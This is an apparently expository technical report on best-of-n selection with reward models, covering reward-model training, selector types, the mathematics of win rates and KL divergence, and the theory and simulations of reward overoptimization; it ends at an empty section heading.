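# Best-of-n selection with a reward model, and what it does to measured model quality

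## How best-of-n selection works

In best-of-n selection, also called best-of-n sampling or reranking, a language model writes n responses to one prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. Snorkel AI, a machine-learning company, reported that its 7-billion-parameter language model scored 30.22 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with one response per prompt, and 34.86 when a reward model chose among 16. The method uses extra computation when answering and doesn't change the language model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) tells readers to keep this in mind when comparing the method with training. He also says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

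Three OpenAI papers are the usual starting points in the literature. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one that scored highest, mainly to test the scoring model. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used selection to produce its answers, choosing among 4, 16 or 64 that a model had written using a web browser. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) chose among 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem.

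### The procedure

The language model here goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, write the procedure out formally. In steps:

1. Take a prompt x.
2. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the policy, each independently of the others.
3. Compute one score per response, rᵢ = r(x, yᵢ).
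4. Return the response with the largest rᵢ and discard the rest.

Step 2 needs a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). At zero the model always takes the most likely token, so n draws would give n copies of one text. Nakano and colleagues chose 0.8 after tuning it with human evaluations. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.7 for their hundred solutions but zero for the single-guess baseline. That is a sensible way to show each method at its best, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the temperature changes too.

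The samples also have to differ in useful ways, so a model that is more accurate with one sample can be a worse source of candidates. Cobbe and colleagues found that as they kept fine-tuning their model on the same problems, its accuracy with one guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell. They therefore stopped after two passes through the data.

Step 4 uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten, or applying any other transformation that keeps their order, does not change which response wins. Stiennon and colleagues mention this as one of the attractions. The step can return only a response that the policy wrote, which limits how good the result can be. Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that this does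 not ensure the selector will pick it.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most scoring models in this literature learn from comparisons. People see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal response. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained on around 16,000 of them. Stiennon and colleagues released nearly 65,000.

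Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give a typical preference pair for the question of who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was the accurate one but also longer and more careful in tone. The label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of other pairs which of them tends to matter.

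To build the model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and put in a small layer that outputs a single number. They then fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

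$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the person chose and y_r the one they rejected. If the chosen response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

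The formula assumes that one number captures how good a response is for its prompt, and that only the gap between two numbers affects the choice. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. The formula treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared underlying value, and the standard fitting method treats each comparison as independent of the others.

These assumptions are all false to some degree. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive and that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. Labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only 73% of a set of summary comparisons, though some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences in taste. Comparisons also aren't independent when developers turn one ranking of several responses into many pairs. Lambert recounts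 that OpenAI ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, found that shuffling the resulting pairs into the data made the reward model overfit, and had to group them by prompt. The formula is still used because it is a workable approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* states explicitly that the formula does not imply that human values are really scalar or logistic.

Because the predicted probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change them. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that raw scores from such a model are not comparable across prompts, so a 3 on one question and a 2 on another don't show which answer is better. This doesn't affect best-of-n, since all n candidates answer the same prompt, but averaging raw rewards over a benchmark requires scores that are comparable across prompts.

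A reward model is a proxy for what people prefer, and a developer who uses it to choose from too many responses can run into overoptimization, where true quality rises and then falls as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from this pattern.

### Kinds of selector

Anything that can pick one response out of n can serve as the selector. The scalar reward model just described takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs one number, so it must be run n times to score n responses.

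In mathematics and code, a reward model can be trained on whether solutions are correct rather than on human preferences. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to output the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning and are still labeled correct. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning, so ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining the step scores, such as taking the mean or the lowest.

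A pairwise ranker compares two responses side by side. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that scoring responses separately misses small differences between good ones, and that even people find quality hard to judge without a direct comparison. Their ranker takes the prompt and both candidates as one input and scores each candidate relative to the other. Swapping the order of the candidates can change the result, so the full method runs every pair in both orders, which takes n(n−1) comparisons, or 240 for 16 responses. A faster variant compares the best candidate so far with each remaining one in turn, which takes 15 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues designed the ranker to choose among the outputs of eleven different language models. PairRM, the selector in Snorkel AI's experiment, is a later version, and its model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*,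 also recommends it for best-of-n sampling from a single model. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, was trained on six preference datasets, and accepts up to 412 tokens per candidate.

The remaining common choice is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to judge impartially, compare two answers, ignore their length and order, explain the judgment briefly and finish with a verdict. The model needs no special training, but Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models. They have mainly been used to grade answers on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, so the same kind of model may select the answers in an experiment, grade them, or both.

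### Policy, selector, evaluator

The policy writes the responses, the selector picks one, and the evaluator grades that pick for the benchmark. The evaluator may be an answer key, software tests, a language model, or people. In Snorkel AI's case, the policy was the 7-billion-parameter model, the selector was PairRM, and the evaluator was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, uses separate models to generate, select and evaluate responses. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generates eight responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8. A small scoring layer on top of a different model, Gemma 2, selects one of them. Two other reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, act as evaluators. The baseline is a response picked at random from the same eight, so any gain over it must come from the selection. Because the evaluators are also reward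 models, a gain shows agreement with two other proxies for human preference, and may or may not mean that people would like the answers better.

To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know which of these components it describes. The 30.22 is one evaluator's score for the policy alone, while the 34.86 is for that policy combined with PairRM. A person who downloads only the language model therefore does not get the system that scored 34.86.

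### Four scores from one set of samples

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the right answer is 408, and a policy gives four responses. The figures are invented.

| Response | Final answer | Correct? | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | yes | 1.3 |
| B | 398 | no | 1.7 |
| C | 408 | yes | 0.6 |
| D | 418 | no | −0.4 |

The single-sample score is the expected score of one sampled response. Two of the four responses are correct, so the estimate is 50%. The selected score is the score of the response with the highest reward, which is 0% here because that response, B, is wrong. The oracle score is what a perfect selector would get, which is 100% here because the pool contains a correct response. On right-or-wrong tasks, the oracle score equals pass@n, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct (Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N). Majority vote ignores the rewards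 and submits the most common final answer, here 408, which also scores 100%. It works only where final answers can match exactly, so it is of little use for essays or advice.

A real benchmark averages these results over hundreds of prompts. The score on a single prompt is sensitive to small changes in reward, since raising A's reward by half a point would change the selected score from 0 to 100%.

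The same four samples also yield estimates for smaller n, by averaging over every subset of that size. With K samples of which M are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is

$$1 - \binom{K-M}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k},$$

where the fraction is the probability that a random subset of k contains no correct response. For k = 2 this gives 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The selected score for two samples is the share of the six possible pairs in which the higher-scoring response is correct, which is three out of six. As n goes from one to four, the oracle score runs 50, 83, 100, 100, and the selected score runs 50, 50, 25, 0. The oracle score can never fall as n grows, while the selected score has no such guarantee.

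Papers use "best-of-k" for two quantities that are easy to confuse. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the expected reward of the highest-reward sample, and correctly notes that this never falls as k grows and equals pass@k when rewards are right-or-wrong. This is an oracle score, because the reward that picks the response also measures success. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) uses the term for a selected score, where a response is picked by a score and then checked for correctness. Since the oracle score cannot fall as k grows, a rising best-of-k curve is evidence about the selector only when it plots the selected score.

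### What n samples cost

Best-of-n requires n generations and n scorings per prompt, or more scorings if a pairwise ranker compares every pair. With a selector as small as PairRM, generation takes most of the compute. Cobbe and colleagues by default used a verifier the same size as the model that wrote the solutions, so scoring also took substantial compute.

The wait is harder to predict. The n samples are independent, so a server can in principle generate them all at once, but Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons why a larger batch still takes longer. Some responses may have to queue when the server is full. The batch isn't finished until its longest response is, and the longest of 16 tends to be longer than the longest of 4. Generating more responses at once can also slow every step, though only slightly when the server is already handling many others.

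Developers can reduce the computation that best-of-n requires. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes a method called Speculative Rejection, which abandons unpromising responses before they are finished. Jacobson and colleagues draw a first batch and ask for a second only if the likely gain in reward justifies the expected delay. Even with these methods, best-of-n uses extra computation on every prompt. When Nakano and colleagues adopted it, they noted that it needed no further training of the policy but used more computation each time someone asked a question.

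## What the mathematics predicts

Part of what best-of-n does to a score follows from probability alone. In the simplest case, the same reward model both selects and evaluates. It picks one of n responses, then compares that pick with a single ordinary response from the same policy. The pick's win rate is the share of such comparisons it wins.

The win rate of best-of-n against an ordinary response can be worked out by considering n + 1 responses to the same prompt. One, chosen at random, serves as the ordinary response, and the reward model picks the best of the other n. The pick loses only if the ordinary response has the highest score of all n + 1. All the responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the chance of a loss is 1/(n + 1). The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees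 on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument and then a formal proof.

This result does not depend on the quality of the reward model. If a reward model only scored longer responses higher, the responses it selected at n = 16 would still have a 94% win rate when judged by that same model. The same would be true of a program that assigned every possible text an arbitrary fixed number. Such a win rate therefore shows that the selection code works, but not that the answers got better.

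Ties can lower the win rate of best-of-n over a single ordinary response below n/(n + 1). For example, if a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes", best-of-n with many samples almost always picks "yes", but the ordinary response is also "yes" half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate levels off at 75%. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound in general, and that the shortfall is at most (n − 1)δ/2 if different responses never have equal scores and no single response has a probability above δ. With δ = 0.001 and n = 16, the shortfall is less than one percentage point. For paragraphs of free text, n/(n + 1) is close to exact.

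### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n turns the policy's distribution over responses into a new one that favors high scores. Researchers usually measure the distance between the two with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, taken over responses from the new distribution. They want a small divergence because a policy close to the original has probably kept its other abilities.

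The value follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response, so that u = 0.9 means it beats 90% of them. For ordinary responses u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a response by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

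With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.64 at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. It grows only logarithmically with n and does not depend on the reward model's quality. The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the original model.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that the policy practically never writes the same response twice. In the yes-or-no example, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the user draws, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n times the probability of the response that selection returns is far below one, but the error can grow without limit when that product is far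 above one. In their test on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around n = 20 for prompts with an obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?"

The KL formula is accurate enough for essays. When it is wrong, it overstates how far best-of-n moves the policy, so published curves of win rate against KL make the method look slightly worse than it is.

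### The best trade-off, by the selector's own ranking

A developer could raise the win rate in other ways, such as by training the policy with reinforcement learning. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved which policy has the highest possible win rate against the original at a given KL divergence from it. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by an amount proportional to e^(cu), where u is again the share of responses that the response beats and c sets how far the policy moves.

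Best-of-n multiplies by nuⁿ⁻¹ instead, which has almost the same effect. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons, and the ideal policy at the same divergence wins about 67.6%. Gui and colleagues found that the gap is widest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows, so they call best-of-n "essentially optimal."

Optimal here means the most wins per unit of KL divergence, not per unit of computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed score. If one response in 16 passes, this rule needs 16 draws on average, the same number as best-of-16. Its responses win 97% of comparisons, against 94% for best-of-16, but its KL divergence is 2.77, against 1.84. If the threshold is lowered until the divergence is also 1.84, the win rate falls to about 92%.

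The more important qualification is that the theorem of Gui and colleagues uses the same reward function to rank the samples and to decide which response wins a comparison. They assume this function is the true one. In their experiments, they treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the truth and relabeled the human preference data with it. But the proof works for any ranking. If the selector ranks responses by length, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way to win comparisons of length. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use best-of-n only if a developer has other grounds for trusting the ranking.

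A low KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy still behaves much like the original model. Gui and colleagues point out that policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently, and in their training experiments, response length changed substantially in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect.

### When the selector makes mistakes

In practice, a benchmark has its own evaluator, and neither the evaluator nor the selector measures quality perfectly. The worked example below is this report's own calculation. For one prompt, it assigns three numbers to every response the policy might write: the selector's score S, the true quality T and the evaluator's score E. It assumes that the three are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the policy's responses.

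Under that assumption T splits into a part that follows S and a part that has nothing to do with S:

$$T = \rho_{ST}\, S + \sqrt{1-\rho_{ST}^2}\; Z,$$

where ρ_ST is the correlation between S and T, and Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. The selector picks the response with the highest S. Its choice carries no information about Z, so Z still averages zero for the chosen response. The average S of the chosen response is mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The same reasoning applies to E, and so

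$$\text{true gain} = \rho_{ST}\, m_n, \qquad \text{reported gain} = \rho_{SE}\, m_n.$$

A perfect selector, whose scores have a correlation of 1 with true quality, gains mₙ standard deviations, the most any selector can gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* contains a proof of this limit for a similar Gaussian model, along with the classical result that mₙ never exceeds √(2 log n). Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the compute needed for generation but raises the limit by about a third.

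Suppose the selector's score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and 0.8 with the evaluator's score. Two jointly normal scores with correlation ρ rank a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of response pairs in the same order. The selector's ranking therefore matches true quality on 67% of pairs and the evaluator's ranking on 80%.

| n | Expected maximum mₙ | True gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
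| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.87 |

At n = 16, the responses improve by 0.88 standard deviations, but the benchmark score rises by 1.41. The ratio of reported to true gain is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, at every n, because mₙ cancels. Plotting the benchmark score against n won't show the exaggeration, because the reported and true gains rise and flatten in the same way.

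The evaluator's own accuracy does not appear in the ratio either. With the two correlations above, the evaluator would overstate the gain by 60% even if its correlation with true quality were as high as 0.9. The overstatement comes from errors it shares with the selector. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between selector and evaluator would be the product of their correlations with true quality, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the benchmark would report a gain of 0.79, slightly below the true one. Any correlation above 0.45 comes from shared errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Testing the evaluator's accuracy on unselected responses can miss these shared errors completely.

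Win rates shrink in the same way. If the selected response has selector score s, the chance that it beats an ordinary response on true quality is Φ(ρ_ST s/√(2 − ρ_ST²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the likely values of s at n = 16 gives about 74%. The same responses win about 87% of the time when the evaluator scores them, and 94% when the selector scores them.

A selector can be summarized by its recovery, the share of the gap between random choice and perfect choice that it closes. In this model, recovery is ρ_ST mₙ/mₙ = ρ_ST, the correlation between selector score and true quality. A selector with a correlation of 0.5 therefore recovers half of the possible gain for any n. With 16 samples, it does about as well as a perfect selector with three.

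The benefit of best-of-n depends on how well the reward model's scores correlate with quality among responses to the same prompt. A reward model may give high scores to answers to easy questions and low scores to answers to hard ones. Its scores would then track quality well over a whole benchmark, but they might be of little help in choosing among 16 answers to one hard question.

### Errors with heavy tails

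In the Gaussian model, more samples always help, if only a little, as long as the selector's score correlates positively with quality. The 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this depends on the shape of the normal distribution. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) If the selector's score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, extreme errors are far rarer than moderate ones because the normal distribution thins out so quickly. A very high score therefore most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error, so picking high scores still improves quality somewhat.

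That reasoning fails when errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme errors are then common enough that a very high score most likely comes from an unremarkable response with a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound. Their theorems concern a threshold, but best-of-n is similar for large n because the winning response usually scores in roughly the top 1/n.

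A hypothetical example shows how a test at small n can miss the decline. Suppose a selector ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in a thousand, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score. If none of the n samples triggers the fault, the expected gain is mₙ. If any does, the selector returns a faulty response, and the expected gain is zero. The overall expected gain is therefore 0.999ⁿ × mₙ. At n = 16 this is 1.74 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 without the fault, so a developer who tested with 16 samples would find the selector nearly flawless. The expected gain is 2.27 at n = 100, but it falls to 1.19 at n = 1,000 and to almost zero at n = 5,000.

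Keeping the KL divergence from the original policy small does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that, with such errors, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and a divergence close to zero but are no better than the original.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails. They scored 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. A smaller reward model also gave roughly normal scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores and found none large enough to produce the catastrophic case. This is decent evidence for light tails, but it covers only two models, and the search may have missed sequences with more extreme scores.

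Yet researchers have measured overoptimization in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of quality. In their example, the selector is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. Only middling responses can receive a large error, so they get almost all of the highest scores, and strong selection returns quality to its starting level even without heavy-tailed errors. One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects more generally that its model of independent noise doesn't capture why people worry about proxies, which is that a proxy that works in familiar cases may stop tracking the goal in unfamiliar ones.

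When the reward model's errors are independent of response quality, selecting for high scores never yields worse quality on average than picking at random. But if the reward model systematically overscores some kind of bad response, selection can lower average quality below that of a random pick.

### Right-or-wrong tasks

For questions with a correct answer, quality takes only two values, so the joint normal model doesn't apply directly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) instead compares the highest score among the correct responses with the highest score among the wrong ones. Selection succeeds if the correct response's score is higher.

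Suppose the scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong responses with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 exactly when a correct response outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which here requires μ_c > μ_w. When n is very large, the standard deviations matter most, because the highest score grows faster with n in the group whose scores vary more. So if correct responses score higher on average but wrong responses vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. In the opposite case, accuracy can fall at first and recover later.

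Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up:

$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

n* is a rough scale for the turning point, not the exact best n, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. If correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0, then n* is about 7 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. A developer would have to know both spreads precisely to predict whether 16 samples are too many, and the spreads differ from one prompt to the next. Yano and colleagues propose estimating them without an answer key, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. That assumption fails on exactly the questions where the selector prefers the wrong answer.

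Accuracy can collapse here even though both groups of scores are normally distributed. As in the example with middling responses, this happens because the size of the selector's errors depends on the quality of the response.

Even when accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, it does so slowly with an imperfect selector. A perfect selector fails only when none of the n samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues find that with an imperfect selector and normally distributed scores, the failure rate shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n. Pass@n curves can therefore greatly overstate the accuracy a real selector will deliver.

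### Is best-of-n the best use of the samples?

Two theoretical papers, both co-written by Adam Block, reach seemingly opposite conclusions. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal in general and can deteriorate when n is large. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) conclude that it is optimal once n is tuned.

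The two papers share a framework. An algorithm can draw responses to a prompt from the policy and receive their scores, and it must return one response. Its regret is how far it falls short of a better policy, called the comparator. The smallest achievable regret depends on the selector's errors and on coverage, which is how often the policy produces the kind of response the comparator would give.

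#### Expected true reward

Huang and colleagues measure regret in expected true reward, so the size of each success or failure counts. For the selector they assume a bound on ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the policy's own responses. Their coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's responses, of how many times likelier the comparator is to write that response than the policy is. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

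$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon .$$

The term C/n accounts for the risk that none of the n samples is as good as the comparator's answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The loss from the selector's mistakes is captured by √n ε, which increases with n. A response that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples hardly affects the selector's average error, even if its score is far too high. But it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the selector will choose it.

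The best n balances these two terms and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √C ε, and that for every n there are problems with small C on which best-of-n has regret of at least order ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01 and constants are ignored, the regret is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for an ideal method. They describe an algorithm that discounts high scores on unlikely responses and achieves the lower figure.

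Best-of-n matches the ideal dependence on ε under a stricter assumption, uniform coverage. This assumption limits how many times likelier any single response can be under the comparator than under the model being sampled, whereas the assumption on C only requires the average of that ratio to be moderate. Huang and colleagues expect the limit to be much larger than the average in general, which would make this guarantee weak.

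#### Win rate

Sriraman and Block measure regret in win rate against the policy itself, with true quality deciding each comparison. Their selector error, ε_pw, is the share of pairs of the policy's responses that the selector and true quality order differently, with half weight for pairs tied under only one of them. For coverage, they use 𝓔_M, the amount of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the policy's probability. If 𝓔_M is small, about M samples are enough to imitate the comparator closely.

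Leaving out constants and logarithms again, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$n\,\varepsilon_{pw} + \mathcal{E}_n .$$

They prove that no algorithm in the framework can guarantee less than the best balance of these two terms, up to constants. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Quality can still decline as n grows, because the term n ε_pw keeps growing. To prevent this, they suggest drawing many samples, keeping a fixed top fraction by score, and returning one of those at random.

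#### Why both results hold

Conclusions about whether best-of-n is optimal differ mainly because some proofs use expected reward and others use win rate. Suppose one response in a hundred is worth 100 points and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. A selector that always finds a 100-point response earns a hundred times as much expected reward as one that always returns the best of the rest. Yet their win rates against ordinary responses from the policy are 99.5% and 99%. Sriraman and Block explain that earlier proofs of suboptimality rely on rare responses with a high expected reward, which hardly affect the win rate.

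The two theorems also make different assumptions about the selector, and neither assumption implies the other. Doubling every score leaves best-of-n's choices and ε_pw unchanged but can make the squared error large. Conversely, Sriraman and Block construct a selector with arbitrarily small squared error that still misorders a substantial share of pairs, because the responses in those pairs are almost equally good. They also show that a small ε_pw doesn't guarantee a small regret in expected reward, so their theorem could not have overturned the earlier one.

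On right-or-wrong tasks, maximizing accuracy also maximizes the win rate. If best-of-n is correct with probability a and the policy with probability b, the win rate of best-of-n over the policy, with ties counted as half, is 1/2 + (a − b)/2, which increases with a. According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier analysis already implies that tuned best-of-n is optimal in this case, and their own bound gives the same result.

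The disagreement is over which goal to adopt for open-ended answers. Sriraman and Block argue that reward models learn only from comparisons, so a numerical true reward may have no meaning beyond how it ranks responses. That is persuasive for a chat benchmark that counts wins, but less so where it matters how much worse one response is than another. Dangerous medical advice and clumsily worded advice each lose a single comparison. For such uses, their suggestion that the earlier finding of suboptimality is an artifact of its assumptions seems too strong.

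Neither theorem helps much in choosing n for a particular system. Both describe the worst selector with a given error rate, and their guarantees are informative only for very accurate selectors. The selector in the Gaussian example misorders a third of all pairs, so at n = 16 the term n ε_pw is above 5. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, yet the true win rate in that example is 74% and still rising with n. If a selector misordered just as many pairs but with a different pattern of errors, its win rate could already be falling.

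## Simulations in which the true quality is known

Testing these predictions requires the true quality of thousands of responses to the same prompt, and paying people to rate them all would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model stand in for the people. They took a large reward model, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The simulation has four steps:

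1. The policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model picks the better one in each pair.
2. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those choices.
3. The policy writes n responses to a new prompt, and the proxy selects one.
4. The gold model scores the selected response.

The proxy is trained on the gold model's choices but not its scores, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 of those for testing. They rescaled the gold scores so that the scores of the policy's ordinary responses had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

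In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to match the approximate rate at which human annotators disagree. They sampled up to n = 12,500 responses per prompt. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, which helps explain why few experiments go further.

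### The overoptimization curve

As n grows, the proxy's score for the selected response keeps rising, while the gold score rises, peaks and falls. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n fits a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, as in the previous section, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new gold scores accurately. This makes the formula more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the results.

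The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the value of d at the maximum.) The gold score falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. KL is then four times its value at the peak, which can require a far larger n.

For example, suppose the peak is at n = 64. The formula then gives 70% of the maximum gain at n = 4, 94% at n = 16, and still 87% at n = 1,000, which is more than 15 times the best n. The gain doesn't disappear until n is about 890,000. Overshooting does much more harm with a weak proxy. If the peak is at n = 4, the gain is gone by n = 34.

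The formula also shows where the Gaussian model of the previous section fails. In that model the true gain is proportional to mₙ, the expected maximum of n normal draws. Since mₙ is close to 1.3d for every n from 4 to 1,000, the model predicts a nearly straight line in d, like the term αd, but the measured curve differs from that line by βd². Gao and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, in which random noise in the proxy makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, and β comes mostly from selected responses that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

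Larger proxies peak later and reach higher gold scores because β falls as the proxy grows. Both coefficients change roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. More preference data also helps, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't improve it.

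Policy size had less effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and so at almost the same n. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

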